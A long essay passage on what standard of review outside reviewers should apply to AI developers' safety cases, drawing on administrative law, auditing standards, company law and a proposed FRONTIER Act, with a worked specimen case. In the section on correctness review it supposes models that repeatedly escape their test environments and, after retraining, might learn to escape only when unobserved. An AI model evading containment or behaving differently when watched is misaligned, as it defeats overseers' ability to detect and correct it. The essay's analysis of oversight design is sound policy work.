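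NHTSA had assumed that carmakers would put airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981, they were planning to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and owners could easily and permanently detach most of those belts. The agency concluded that it could no longer count on the rule to protect more people, and that a rule costing about $1 billion was no longer reasonable.

A court applying the arbitrary-and-capricious test may not substitute its judgement for the agency's. But the agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. White listed four grounds on which a court would normally set a rule aside:

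- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem".
- It offered an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it.
- Its explanation or decision is so implausible that neither a difference in view nor expertise could account for it.

Most of the list concerns how the agency reached its decision, and only the last ground comes close to assessing the outcome. White added that a court may uphold a decision of "less than ideal clarity" if it can reasonably follow the agency's reasoning. As in Canada, though, the court may not supply a justification that the agency never gave.

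NHTSA failed the test in two ways, as Pierce (2026) recounts. If detachable belts would save few lives, the agency could have required airbags, which the rule already permitted, but it did not consider doing so. It also relied on a finding that its own evidence contradicted. The justices were unanimous about the airbags but split five to four over the belts. William Rehnquist, writing for the four, thought that a newly elected administration was entitled to reweigh the costs and benefits.

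NHTSA was also reversing its own policy, and White held that an agency rescinding a rule must give a reasoned analysis of the change, beyond what might be required if it had never acted. A developer that relaxes a threshold between one model and the next is in a similar position. It may have good grounds, such as evidence that the old threshold measured the wrong thing, but its safety case should explain those grounds as well as argue for the new threshold.

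The justices sent the matter back without ordering airbags, and NHTSA had to reconsider, keep the rule, or amend it in a way that its analysis supported. According to a later brief from the U.S. Department of Justice, the Secretary of Transportation then required passive restraints in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986, more than three years after the judgment. A reviewer who sends a safety case back should therefore say what happens in the meantime. The developer has a reason to answer quickly if the delay keeps its model unreleased, but if customers are already using the model, the public bears the risk while the developer rewrites the case.

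### Deference on scientific predictions

Less than three weeks before the car case, the same court had upheld a much bolder assumption. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards to assume that certain long-lived nuclear wastes would release nothing once sealed in a permanent repository. Nobody had yet chosen a site. The Commission admitted that a geological fault, a meteor strike or human intrusion could let in water that might carry radioactive material out, but it still entered the release as zero in a table that the boards had to use for every plant.

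An appeals court objected that these uncertainties should be able to affect a decision about an individual plant. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. Justice O'Connor wrote in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983) that a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise at the frontiers of science, a line that any AI developer would want to quote.

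O'Connor also treated two other factors as particularly important. The assumption served a limited purpose, since the Commission had separate programmes for choosing a disposal method and a site. And the zero was a single entry in a table in which the Commission deliberately overstated other releases. It assumed, for instance, that all the volatile materials in the fuel would escape before the repository was sealed. The Commission could reasonably offset optimism about one stage with pessimism about another.

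The Commission had also been open about what it did not know. It listed the ways in which a repository could fail, and its staff estimated the probabilities and modelled where contaminated water would go. Nobody in the case seriously disputed that safe storage was more likely than not. Two commissioners had doubts about the assumption, but even they thought it served its limited purpose, and O'Connor found their views significant.

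The specimen developer could claim very little of this deference. Its whole argument for release rests on the claim that its model cannot do the dangerous task, and nothing else in the case overstates the risk to compensate if that claim is wrong. The developer also counted 260 refusals as failures without telling the reader. The novelty of AI would not excuse any of these defects. To come closer to the nuclear regulator's position, the developer would have to disclose the refusals, estimate what would follow if its claim about the model were false, and point to another step where it had deliberately overstated the risk.

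### Recent US rulings

The largest recent change concerns questions of law. From 1984, US courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now have to decide for themselves what a statute means. The ruling moved statutory interpretation from reasonableness review to correctness review. Courts still defer to an agency's findings of fact and policy choices.

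Bolinder (2026) explains the order in which a court must now review an agency's decision. The court first identifies the statute that gives the agency its authority, works out how far that authority extends, and decides whether the agency stayed within it. The court applies the test from the car case only after those steps. Bolinder objects to courts that skip directly to that test. A well-reasoned decision is still unlawful if the agency had no power to make it.

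Rulings on the deferential stage have been less uniform. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), five justices blocked an air-pollution plan during the lawsuit because they thought the agency had probably failed to explain whether the plan still made sense after many of the states it covered had dropped out. A year later, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on environmental studies and not to micromanage them. The decisions are compatible because an agency can have wide latitude over scientific judgements and still lose when it leaves a serious objection unanswered. In *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, Pierce urges the Court to keep the strong version of the duty to give reasons.

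Canadian courts usually review an official's reading of the governing statute for reasonableness, while American courts now decide for themselves what the statute means. A reviewer of safety cases has to make the same choice about the rules the developer claims to have followed. If a framework prohibits release when a model gives "significant" help to an attacker, the letter of engagement should state whether the developer's reading of "significant" binds the reviewer.

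### How auditors test an estimate

A bank's accounts include a figure for loans that customers will not repay, and an insurer's include one for claims that it has yet to settle. Nobody knows the true number when the accounts come out. Two standards govern how auditors test such figures: ISA 540, which is international, and AS 2501, which the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) issued for audits of companies listed in the United States. Both direct the auditor to ask whether the estimate is reasonable under the accounting rules, and both offer three ways of finding out, which auditors can combine:

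- Test the company's process. The auditor examines the method, checks that the data are accurate and complete, and asks whether the company has a reasonable basis for its main assumptions.
- Form an independent estimate or range, using the auditor's own model and assumptions or some of the company's, and compare the company's figure with it.
- Look at later events. If a customer pays a disputed bill in full before the auditor signs the report, the payment is good evidence of what the bill was worth at the end of the year.

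Testing the process resembles what a Canadian judge does under reasonableness review. The judge must not form an independent range, because that would mean creating their own standard and measuring the official's work against it.

Even so, an auditor who forms a range is not doing correctness review, because the company can differ from the auditor without being wrong. The auditor can accept any figure within the range, even if they would have chosen another. If the company's figure lies outside the range, the auditor measures the error from the nearest end. When the evidence supports a single figure, the audit is closer to correctness review, because the auditor treats any gap between that figure and the company's as a misstatement, though it may be too small to matter.

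If auditors could include every value that might conceivably be true, an auditor who knew less would set a wider range and pass more estimates. Both standards guard against this by limiting the range to amounts that the evidence supports and the auditor has judged reasonable. If a company has not dealt properly with the uncertainty in its figure, ISA 540 requires the auditor to ask the company for more work before falling back on an independent estimate.

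Auditors also look for estimates that are each defensible but all favour the company. This is a particular danger in safety cases, where developers often multiply estimates together. If a developer multiplies four estimates and sets each at a third of what a neutral expert would choose, no single estimate looks outrageous, but the calculated risk is too low by a factor of 81.

### The specimen case under each method

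The developer in our example claims that release adds less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. Suppose the developer's best estimate is 1 in 15,000, and the reviewer estimates a range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100. The top of that range is 200 times the bottom. The developer's limit of 1 in 10,000 is twice the lowest value and a hundredth of the highest.

Two versions of the case help show how the methods differ. In the original, the developer treats 260 refusals as proof that the model cannot do the task. In the rewritten version, the developer concedes that the model sometimes succeeds but argues that the risk is still 1 in 15,000, because there are few capable attackers and a filter covers every route to the model. The reviewer finds no serious flaw in this reasoning but remains less optimistic than the developer about the attackers and the filter, so keeps the same range.

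| | Original version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonableness review | Send back: the conclusion does not follow from the trials | Accept, if the developer has answered the serious objections |
| Correctness review | Reject: the risk is probably above the limit | Reject, for the same reason |
| Auditor's methods | Send back: the process fails the test | Send back: the estimate is within the range, but the range is too wide to support a release |

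A reasonableness reviewer sends the original safety case back because it treats the model's refusal as inability, which is a logical flaw at the most important step. The reviewer would do so even if the true risk were one in a billion. The rewritten version passes. The reviewer's own range plays no direct part in either result, and a reviewer who strictly followed the Canadian judges would never have worked one out.

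A reviewer who suspects that the risk is a hundred times the limit should still raise the concern, and can do so by asking what would happen to the estimate if ten times as many capable people tried to misuse the model. If the developer has no answer, it has neglected an important aspect of the problem, and the reviewer sends the case back. But if the developer gives good evidence that few people have the necessary skills, the reviewer has to accept the answer, even while privately expecting more attackers.

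For correctness review, the reviewer must reach an answer to the developer's question, which requires deciding how likely the different parts of the range are. Suppose the risk is equally likely to fall within any doubling in the range. The share of the range below the limit is then ln 2 divided by ln 200, or about 13%. The average risk is (0.01 − 0.00005) divided by ln 200, or about 0.0019 (1 in 530). The reviewer would conclude that the risk is probably above the limit and reject both versions. A reviewer with the same range who thought the low end much more likely could accept both. If the reviewer cannot say which parts of the range are more likely, the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof.

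The developer's reasons matter less under correctness review than under reasonableness review. Better reasons might persuade the reviewer to change the range, but if they don't, the determination still fails. Bad reasons can also do less harm. If the reviewer's own range had been 1 in a million to 1 in 50,000, the reviewer would have upheld the original determination despite the mistake about refusals.

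An auditor testing the process would find the same mistake in the original as the reasonableness reviewer and would ask the developer to redo the work. Later events help less here than in accounting. A year without a catastrophe has a 99% chance at the top of the reviewer's range and a 99.995% chance at the bottom, so a quiet year would barely favour one over the other. More frequent events are more informative. If the developer assumed that one dangerous request in a thousand would get past the filter, logs from a limited release could test that assumption within weeks. The reviewer could also check how the developer's assumptions about its previous model turned out.

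The independent range is harder to apply. It includes the estimate of 1 in 15,000, so an auditor applying the accounting rule mechanically would accept the rewritten case. But it also includes 1 in 200, which is fifty times the limit. In financial reporting, a company can sometimes deal with a wide range by publishing its estimate and describing the uncertainty. But a developer has to either release the model or hold it back, and describing the uncertainty in full doesn't settle that choice.

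The rule of correcting to the nearest end of the range is also too generous here. Suppose the developer had claimed a risk of 1 in 50,000, which lies outside the range. The reviewer would correct the figure to 1 in 20,000, which is still below the limit. The developer could then release the model as planned, even though the reviewer thought the risk might be as high as 1 in 100.

A reviewer who uses the auditors' methods should therefore send the rewritten case back and ask for evidence that would narrow the range. Suppose the range is wide because the reviewer is uncertain by a factor of 10 about how many capable people will try, and by a factor of 20 about how often the model's help would determine whether they succeed. Even if the developer proved that the lowest estimate of the number of people was right, the top of the range would fall only to 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit.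 So another survey of likely attackers would not be enough, and the developer would also need stronger evidence about how much the model helps.

If that evidence narrowed the range to between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 12,000, the rewritten case would pass under all three methods. If it narrowed the range to between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500, the correctness reviewer and the auditor would reject the determination. A reasonableness reviewer could still accept it only if the developer had considered the new evidence and given a good reason for discounting it.

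## How far to defer to an AI developer

A reasonableness reviewer accepts the rewritten specimen case and a correctness reviewer rejects it, although both have read the same file. Which of them is right depends on how much weight a developer's judgement deserves. Writers on AI oversight rarely name a standard of review, so anyone comparing the two positions has to piece them together, partly from remarks made in arguments about other topics.

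### The case for deference

Someone could argue for deferring to the developer on four grounds: the developer knows more about its model than the reviewer does, it should stay responsible for the model's safety, review has to be quick, and, without an agreed criterion of adequacy, a reviewer who overrules the developer only replaces the developer's preference with their own.

The people who trained a model know more about it than outside reviewers, partly because they have watched it for months, while an outside group may get four days. But the developer also creates part of this gap, because it decides what to record and what to hand over. A writer from Fathom complains in a Washington Examiner op-ed, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, that the public relies almost entirely on what developers "racing to justify billions in investment" choose to disclose. Germer (2026), in *The accounting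 lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, warns that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. A reviewer who defers because the developer knows more is, in effect, rewarding it for withholding evidence.

The developer's knowledge also covers only some of its claims. The specimen developer's staff know better than anyone how their model behaved in 300 trials, but they have no special insight into how many people want to cause a catastrophe. Outsiders may also catch up on the technical side. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King expects licensed reviewers to recruit former engineers from the big AI companies, along with insurance veterans and experts from AI safety institutes. King works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and supports the bill. Developers will still know more about their models, so reviewers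 have good reason to put an objection to the people who built the model before rejecting their claim, though not to accept whatever they answer.

The premise about responsibility draws on the history of safety cases, which began as a remedy for companies that followed rules without thinking about their own systems. If a reviewer decides everything, the company's staff may stop looking for problems they expect the reviewer to find. But a reviewer can reject a case without redesigning the system, for example by telling the developer that its filter misses a route and leaving the repair to the developer.

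The danger grows when the reviewer also prescribes the fix, as the FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to do. At its next assessment, the IVO would be judging safeguards it had helped design, which auditors call a self-review threat. Legal liability, at least, would not shift to the reviewer, because the bill would make IVOs immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed. It gives developers no matching immunity.

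The opinion newsletter *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* imagines a city where only 3 firms qualify to inspect bridges, every appointment takes 9 months, and an engineer whose design fails never learns why. A new lab might run out of money in such a queue. But the queue comes from a shortage of inspectors, and more deferential inspectors would shorten it only a little. King compares a compliance audit to a professor's quick check that an essay answers the question, and an adequacy assessment to the slower work of judging whether the essay's arguments are sound. A reasonableness reviewer still has to do much of that slower work. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would instead avoid the queue by having an IVO assess the developer continuously, without requiring the IVO's approval before the developer releases a model.

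The worry that a reviewer's preferences will affect the decision is harder to answer. Westover expects auditors to fall back on judgements that no industry standard could define, and a developer that can choose its reviewer will tend to choose a lenient one. But if the reviewer defers, the developer's preference decides instead. Many of the claims in a safety case also don't depend on preference. For example, anyone with the logs can check whether the model refused the task in 260 trials.

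The FRONTIER Act would also make reviewers commit to their methods in advance. An applicant for an IVO licence would submit its tests, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate. Fathom praises the bill for setting "one public standard". That standard requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, but two honest reviewers may weigh a faster cure for cancer against a small chance of mass death very differently. Neither the reviewer nor the developer has special authority to make that judgement.

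### The case for correctness review

A developer that has spent billions on a model earns nothing from it until somebody approves its release. Its staff can reach a convenient answer without lying, because favourable assumptions will look more persuasive to them. Developers also have reasons to be careful, and OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Defenders of deference can reply that reviewers have interests too. King expects IVOs to compete for developers' business, and says that no developer wants an IVO that charges more or has a reputation for being slow. But the two sides' interests do not cancel out, because a reviewer who wants repeat business is also under pressure to approve. The public therefore has a reason to trust reviewers less, but that doesn't justify trusting developers more.

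A more specific problem is that a reasonableness reviewer may accept plausible errors. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post from the Canary Institute about the FRONTIER Act, gives an example. Suppose a developer's models keep escaping from their test environments, the developer retrains them, and the escapes stop. Either the models no longer try to escape, or they have learned to try only when nobody is watching. An outside reviewer would see fewer reports in both cases. A careful person could conclude that the models had improved, so a reasonableness reviewer could accept that conclusion even if it was false. This reviewer can require the developer to discuss the other explanation, but must accept a sensible reason for discounting it. A correctness reviewer would look for further evidence, for instance by testing the models in settings that they could not recognise as tests.

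Reviewers who judge correctness also make plausible errors, and will sometimes overrule a developer who was right. Argument alone can't settle which standard produces better results, because that depends on how often each kind of reviewer errs and how serious the errors are.

Some of those errors are permanent. If a court wrongly upholds a regulation, the agency can repeal it later. But a developer cannot take back a model's weights (the numbers the model learns in training) after publishing them, and nobody can reverse a pandemic. Defenders of deference can answer that irreversible harm calls for a stricter limit on risk, whatever the standard of review. Reasonableness review against a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 might well protect people better than correctness review against a limit of 1 in 1,000. That answer is fair where somebody has imposed a strict limit, but where developers choose their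 own, a reviewer who cannot change the limit can at least examine closely whether the model meets it.

Reasonableness review is also hampered by the lack of an agreed standard. Forty failed attempts might be ample evidence that a model can't write a good sonnet but far too little that it can't help build a weapon. A reviewer who says that no careful decision-maker would have relied on forty attempts needs some idea of how much risk such a person would accept. Many flaws, such as a circular argument or a developer ignoring its own test results, are flaws however much risk is acceptable. But a reviewer who calls the evidence too thin is assuming a limit on acceptable risk and should state it.

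### Courts, company directors and AI developers

Courts usually defer to public bodies for reasons that do not apply to companies. A legislature gives an agency its task and can take it away, voters can remove the politicians who oversee the agency, and the agency does not normally profit from deciding one way rather than another. An AI developer is more like the companies that agencies regulate, and courts give those companies' decisions no such deference when the companies challenge a regulator.

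The FRONTIER Act would follow that pattern. If the Secretary of Commerce issued a final emergency order suspending a model, a court could set the order aside only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The developer would have to show that the Secretary had acted unreasonably. If the evidence could support either side's view, the Secretary's would prevail, even if it was too cautious.

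Company law has a closer precedent for deferring to a private business. Under the business judgment rule, judges in Delaware, where many large US companies have incorporated, presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed their decision served the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, the judges will not ask whether the decision was wise.

Directors can lose this protection. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Trans Union's board had agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chairman. The price was well above the market's, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had not informed themselves properly. Directors with a personal interest in a deal face a stricter test. They generally have to prove that the process and price were fair, unless independent directors or shareholders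 have approved the deal.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. Delaware's statute protects directors who make a balancing decision if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This test comes very close to reasonableness review. But it defines what directors owe to the company and its shareholders, and the statute gives members of the public no claim based on the promised benefit. An outside reviewer who acts for the public therefore can't simply adopt the test.

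The conditions are still worth borrowing. If the specimen developer's safety committee approved the release without learning about the 260 refusals, its decision was uninformed. The condition about conflicts is harder for a developer to meet. In company law, a director who wants the company to profit has no conflict, because the shareholders want that too. But when a company sells a model, it collects the revenue while the public shares the danger. For a reviewer acting on the public's behalf, the company's ordinary wish to make money is therefore a conflict. Shareholders can also protect themselves against one board's bad gamble by investing in many companies, whereas the public cannot diversify away a catastrophe.

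By this reasoning, a reviewer should defer little to executives whose shares gain value from a release, and somewhat more to a well-informed committee with no financial interest in the company.

### Honest mistakes under the FRONTIER Act

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives is much more lenient toward a developer's honest mistakes than a reviewer's. It would require each developer to publish a transparency report with every new model, and would bar the developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression in it. It would excuse statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

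This does much less than reasonableness review, though it looks like the same thing written into law. If the specimen developer's staff sincerely reported that the model could not do the dangerous task, they did not knowingly mislead anyone and would hardly need the excuse. It would matter more for a statement that the developer knew to be inexact, such as a description of a filter that was kept vague for security reasons. Even then, it would only spare the developer a penalty, and nobody would have to accept the statement as true. It also does not cover the report that a very large developer would send to the government after an IVO's assessment. A material misrepresentation or omission in that report could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the penalty clause does not mention knowledge or good faith.

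The IVO would instead assess adequacy, which the July summary from Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), describes as whether the developer's measures "achieve acceptable levels" of risk mitigation. Neither the bill nor the summary names a standard of review, but the wording suggests correctness review because it does not mention whether the developer reasonably believed that its measures were adequate.

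An IVO that got the answer wrong would have no good-faith excuse. The Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence on finding that models it had verified fell short of acceptable mitigation. To keep the licence, the IVO would have to demonstrate all of the following:

- It identified the failure in one of its reports.
- It recommended corrective actions that would have been adequate.
- The failure happened because the developer did not carry them out, and not because of any deficiency in the IVO's own work.

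Suppose an IVO approves the rewritten specimen case after a careful review, and a year later it emerges that attackers can get past the filter with a trick nobody had foreseen. Read literally, the bill would excuse the developer for what it had honestly published, but the IVO would lose its licence. Even if the IVO had criticised the filter and the developer had installed the recommended patch, the IVO would still lose its licence if the patch proved inadequate.

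Such a rule gives an IVO strong reasons to work out its own answer rather than rely on the developer's. It might also make IVOs too cautious, because wrongly rejecting a sound framework is not among the listed grounds for revocation. King calls the threat to the licence a "stark binary incentive" to deliver rigorous results. But an IVO also faces commercial pressure to keep a client who can go elsewhere. A model with inadequate safeguards may run for years without causing visible harm, so an IVO might expect to make many lenient assessments before anyone questioned its licence.

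Somebody would also have to establish that a verified model had fallen short. Fathom speaks of holding verifiers accountable for "real-world outcomes", but the bill's test weighs probable benefits against probable harms. Outcomes alone would not show whether a model had met that test, because a justified release might cause a disaster and a reckless one might hurt nobody. The Under Secretary would have to repeat the IVO's assessment, perhaps with advice from the bill's expert panels, and would face the same question of how far to defer, which the bill does not answer. The bill also does not define "verified", although an IVO would assess a developer's framework and practices rather than certify individual models.

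Only the largest developers would face this scrutiny, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that there are roughly five. King points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before earning any revenue and so escape the IVO requirement. Without revenue, it would not count as a "large" developer either, so it would not have to publish a framework or undergo an audit. It would still have to report critical incidents, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that officials could not subpoena documents about them. The Secretary of Commerce could still suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but otherwise the bill would not require anyone outside the company to judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

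### What the two kinds of error cost

An invented example shows how much depends on the reviewer's skill. Suppose everyone agrees on a limit, so "inadequate" has a clear meaning, and 20 of 100 safety cases are inadequate. A reasonableness reviewer catches 8 of the 20 and wrongly rejects 2 sound cases because their authors argued badly for a true conclusion. A correctness reviewer is equally likely to misjudge a sound case and an inadequate one.

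| | Inadequate cases accepted (of 20) | Sound cases rejected (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonableness review | 12 | 2 |
| Correctness review, 15% error rate | 3 | 12 |
| Correctness review, 40% error rate | 8 | 32 |
| Rejecting every case unread | 0 | 80 |

With a 15% error rate, correctness review avoids 9 false acceptances and adds 10 false rejections, so it is the better choice if a false acceptance is more than 10/9, or about 1.1, times as bad as a false rejection. Most people would expect a dangerous release to be worse than a needless delay by at least that much. With a 40% error rate, correctness review avoids only 4 false acceptances and adds 30 false rejections, which raises the threshold to 7.5. In general, the threshold for an error rate of *e* is (80*e* − 2)/(12 − 20*e*). At 60%, the correctness reviewer accepts as many inadequate cases as the reasonableness reviewer does, so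 the extra rejections can't be justified however bad a false acceptance is.

Even a ratio above 7.5 would not justify hiring the reviewer with the 40% error rate. Compared with reasonableness review, rejecting all 100 cases unread avoids 12 false acceptances but adds 78 false rejections, so it is the better choice at ratios above 6.5. Reasonableness review is better than hiring that reviewer at ratios below 6.5, and blanket rejection is better at ratios above it. The reviewer with the 15% error rate is the best option at ratios between about 1.1 and 23, and blanket rejection is best above 23.

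Catastrophic risks do not always put the ratio far above 23, because accepting an inadequate case does not necessarily cause a catastrophe. It might mean running a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 when the limit was 1 in 10,000. The expected harm from that error is the harm of the catastrophe multiplied by the additional risk. If the ratio is still above 23, the developer should hold the model back, or release it to few people, until better tests make reviewers more accurate.

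Nobody knows which error rate is realistic. Fathom concedes in its op-ed that the field is nowhere near having the science that serious oversight needs. A defender of deference could cite this as a sign that reviewers will often be wrong. But developers depend on the same immature science, so more of their cases may be inadequate than the example assumes. If half of the 100 cases were inadequate and each kind of reviewer kept the same error rates, correctness review with a 15% error rate would be better at any ratio above 0.28.

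A second opinion could also reduce the number of sound cases that a strict reviewer turns away. Suppose every case that the 15% reviewer rejects goes to a second reviewer who is just as accurate and whose mistakes are independent of the first one's. On average, fewer than 2 sound cases would be rejected twice, and between 5 and 6 inadequate ones would be accepted. Both figures are lower than under a single round of reasonableness review, though 12 sound cases would still be delayed. The benefit shrinks if the two reviewers rely on the same tests and so make the same mistakes.

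### Varying the standard by type of claim

Assigning a reviewer a single error rate for a whole safety case is artificial, because the same reviewer can count refusals in a log almost perfectly but predict how many people will attempt an attack little better than chance. This suggests a mixed rule, under which reviewers defer more to the developer on some claims than on others. The version below is a proposal, not an established practice.

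- Facts: the reviewer checks them and rejects false ones. The number of refusals and the routes that a filter covers are examples.
- Inferences: the reviewer decides independently whether the conclusion follows. Knowing a model well does not make refusal the same as inability.
- Forecasts: the reviewer accepts a reasonable one, such as the number of capable attackers next year, if the developer has given its evidence, a range and an answer to the serious objections.
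- Value judgements: the reviewer states them openly and leaves them to whoever has the authority to make them. Neither the developer nor the reviewer gains that authority by knowing more about AI.

Appeal courts defer heavily to trial judges on facts, partly because the trial judge heard the witnesses and they did not. That reason doesn't apply to a safety reviewer who has access to the logs and the running system and can examine the evidence directly. A reviewer without that access should record the developer's factual claims as unverified, since being unable to check a claim is no reason to believe it.

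This rule is weakest on forecasts, where it defers to the developer even though the developer's interests have the most room to affect the answer. The reviewer can compensate, as auditors do, by looking at all the forecasts together. If every forecast favours release, the reviewer should ask the developer to recalculate the risk with equally defensible but less favourable values, and to justify releasing the model if the result exceeds the limit.

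Many claims also combine several types. "The model gives attackers no significant help" includes a measurement of how much it helps, a forecast of who will use it, and a judgement about what counts as significant. The reviewer has to separate these parts before choosing a standard for each. Otherwise, a developer could gain deference through wording alone, for example by writing that it "expects" its filter to cover every route. A claim that somebody could check today is a claim of fact, however the developer words it.

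A reviewer could also apply a stricter standard when a mistaken claim would do more harm. A reasonable forecast from the developer may be enough for a trial with a few hundred customers whose access it can cut off. Before the developer publishes the model's weights, the reviewer should form an independent estimate even of matters that nobody can measure well. The reviewer can use this approach alongside the division by type of claim, and it ties strictness to danger more directly than the FRONTIER Act's revenue thresholds.

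In the rewritten specimen case, a reviewer using the mixed rule would first test whether the filter covers every route, and then check that the estimate of 1 in 15,000 follows from the developer's figures. The reviewer would accept a well-supported forecast of how many people will try to misuse the model, but would not simply accept the developer's figure for how much the model helps them, because specialists can measure much of that now. If the specialists find that it helps three times as much as the developer assumed, and the risk rises in proportion, the estimate becomes 1 in 5,000. That is twice the developer's own limit of 1 in 10,000, so the reviewer rejects the case without having relied on any private view about attackers or acceptable risk. If the specialists confirm the developer's figure, the estimate stands, but the reviewer still has to report that the developer set the limit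 itself.

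## Choosing criteria when none has been agreed

The developer of the specimen case chose its own limit, a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. If a reviewer only reports that limit, readers have to judge for themselves whether it is adequate. If the reviewer objects to it, they need an alternative. Auditors have the same problem when a company asks them to vouch for something other than its accounts, such as its carbon emissions. Their rule is to establish what they will measure the company's claim against, or decline the work.

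### What auditors require of a criterion

The rule is part of IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), in which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board sets out how accountants should do this kind of work. An auditor may accept an engagement only if the criteria are suitable, which means that they have five characteristics. The specimen developer's limit has some of them:

- Relevance: the criterion helps readers of the report to make a decision. A yearly chance of catastrophe is relevant to a decision about release.
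- Completeness: it omits nothing that would be likely to change that decision. The developer's limit covers only catastrophes, so a model that caused thousands of smaller harms could meet it.
- Reliability: different reviewers who apply it in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. The developer has not defined "catastrophe", so one reviewer might count an event with 50 deaths and another only an event with a million.
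- Neutrality: it does not bias the result. The developer picked the figure and earns money if the model meets it.
- Understandability: readers can follow it. Most could follow this limit if they knew what a catastrophe was.

Defining catastrophe would fix the reliability problem but not the lack of neutrality. The IAASB tells auditors to ask who selected the criteria and how much room they leave for bias when applied. It has fewer concerns about an engagement when the people who will use the report helped choose the criteria. It also rejects vague descriptions of someone's expectations, which would rule out a promise that safeguards will be "appropriate".

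An auditor may normally presume that a criterion is suitable if a law prescribes it, or if a recognised body of experts issued it after an open process. A criterion designed for a single engagement gets no such presumption, and it is unsuitable if the result would mislead readers. If the criteria are unsuitable and the client will not change them, the auditor must decline the engagement unless it is required by law. An auditor who discovers the problem later must consider withdrawing, and one who stays on must express a qualified or adverse conclusion, or none at all. According to a paper from AUASB, the Australian auditing standards board, the newer international standard for sustainability reports also makes suitable criteria a precondition.

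If reviewers applied this rule strictly to frontier AI, they would turn down most requests to judge whether a model is safe enough. But IAASB lets an auditor review one part of a subject if suitable criteria exist for that part, though the auditor may need to explain in the report that it does not cover the rest. In the specimen case, a reviewer could accept the claim that the filter covers every route to the model, since anyone can check it against a list of routes. The auditor should also consider whether the company is leaving out a more important part with less favourable results. A reviewer has good reason to ask why a developer wants a review of its filter but not of what the model can do once somebody gets past it.

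### Reporting facts without an opinion

A reviewer can also report facts and leave the judgement to others. IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020) covers engagements in which an accountant carries out procedures agreed with the client and reports the findings, which must be facts that somebody else could verify. The accountant gives no opinion, and readers draw their own conclusions.

For the specimen case, the reviewer might agree to count the refusals in the 300 trials and to send 1,000 dangerous requests through each route to the model. The report could then state that the model refused in 260 of the 300 trials, and that the filter stopped 996 of the 1,000 requests sent through the company's app but none of those sent through the interface for other businesses. Checking these numbers doesn't require a view on acceptable risk, and a board member would learn a good deal from them.

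The main weakness of this approach is that the client helps choose the procedures. A developer could ask a reviewer to confirm that 300 trials took place and that none succeeded, and leave out the refusals. To guard against this, IAASB requires the accountant to refuse the work if they know that the procedures are inappropriate for its purpose. The terms must also be precise enough that people cannot interpret them differently, which rules out "test the filter thoroughly". The report must state its purpose and warn that it may not suit another. Even so, a reader who sees a respected name above a list of reassuring facts may mistake the report for approval.

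The decision-maker who receives such a report still has to judge how safe is safe enough. If that person has no criterion either, the reviewer has only passed the problem on. Most reviews therefore need provisional criteria, and regulators in other industries have several ways to build them.

### The developer's thresholds and common practice

A reviewer who can't name an acceptable level of risk may still be able to name a method for finding one. The European Union's rail agency, ERA, distinguishes the two. Its *Risk acceptance principle* defines a principle as the rules for concluding whether a risk is acceptable. Its *Risk acceptance criteria* defines criteria as the terms of reference for judging whether a specific risk is low enough that nobody has to act immediately to reduce it further.

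EU rail law offers three such principles. Under Regulation 402/2013 from the European Commission (2013), a company that makes a significant change to the railway can evaluate the risk by following codes of practice, comparing the change with a similar part of the railway, or estimating the risk explicitly. It may also combine these.

An AI company's own framework is the nearest thing it has to a code of practice. If a model fails the developer's own threshold, the developer can hardly call the criterion unfair. A pass is much less informative, because the developer may have chosen the threshold with its next model in mind. The reviewer should use the version of the framework in force when the review began and report any later change, because a developer could otherwise turn a failure into a pass by raising the threshold.

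A single developer has less control over industry practice. Common practice is good evidence of what careful people think necessary, but an American case about two tugboats illustrates why it can't be conclusive. In March 1928 the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio weather reports had predicted stronger winds, and other tugs on the same route had taken shelter. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* missed the reports because their only radios belonged to the crew and weren't working.

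The 1932 appeal judgment, reproduced in part in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, held the tugs responsible even though few tug lines supplied radios. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common care, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts have to decide what care requires, and neglecting an essential precaution is not excused because the whole industry neglects it.

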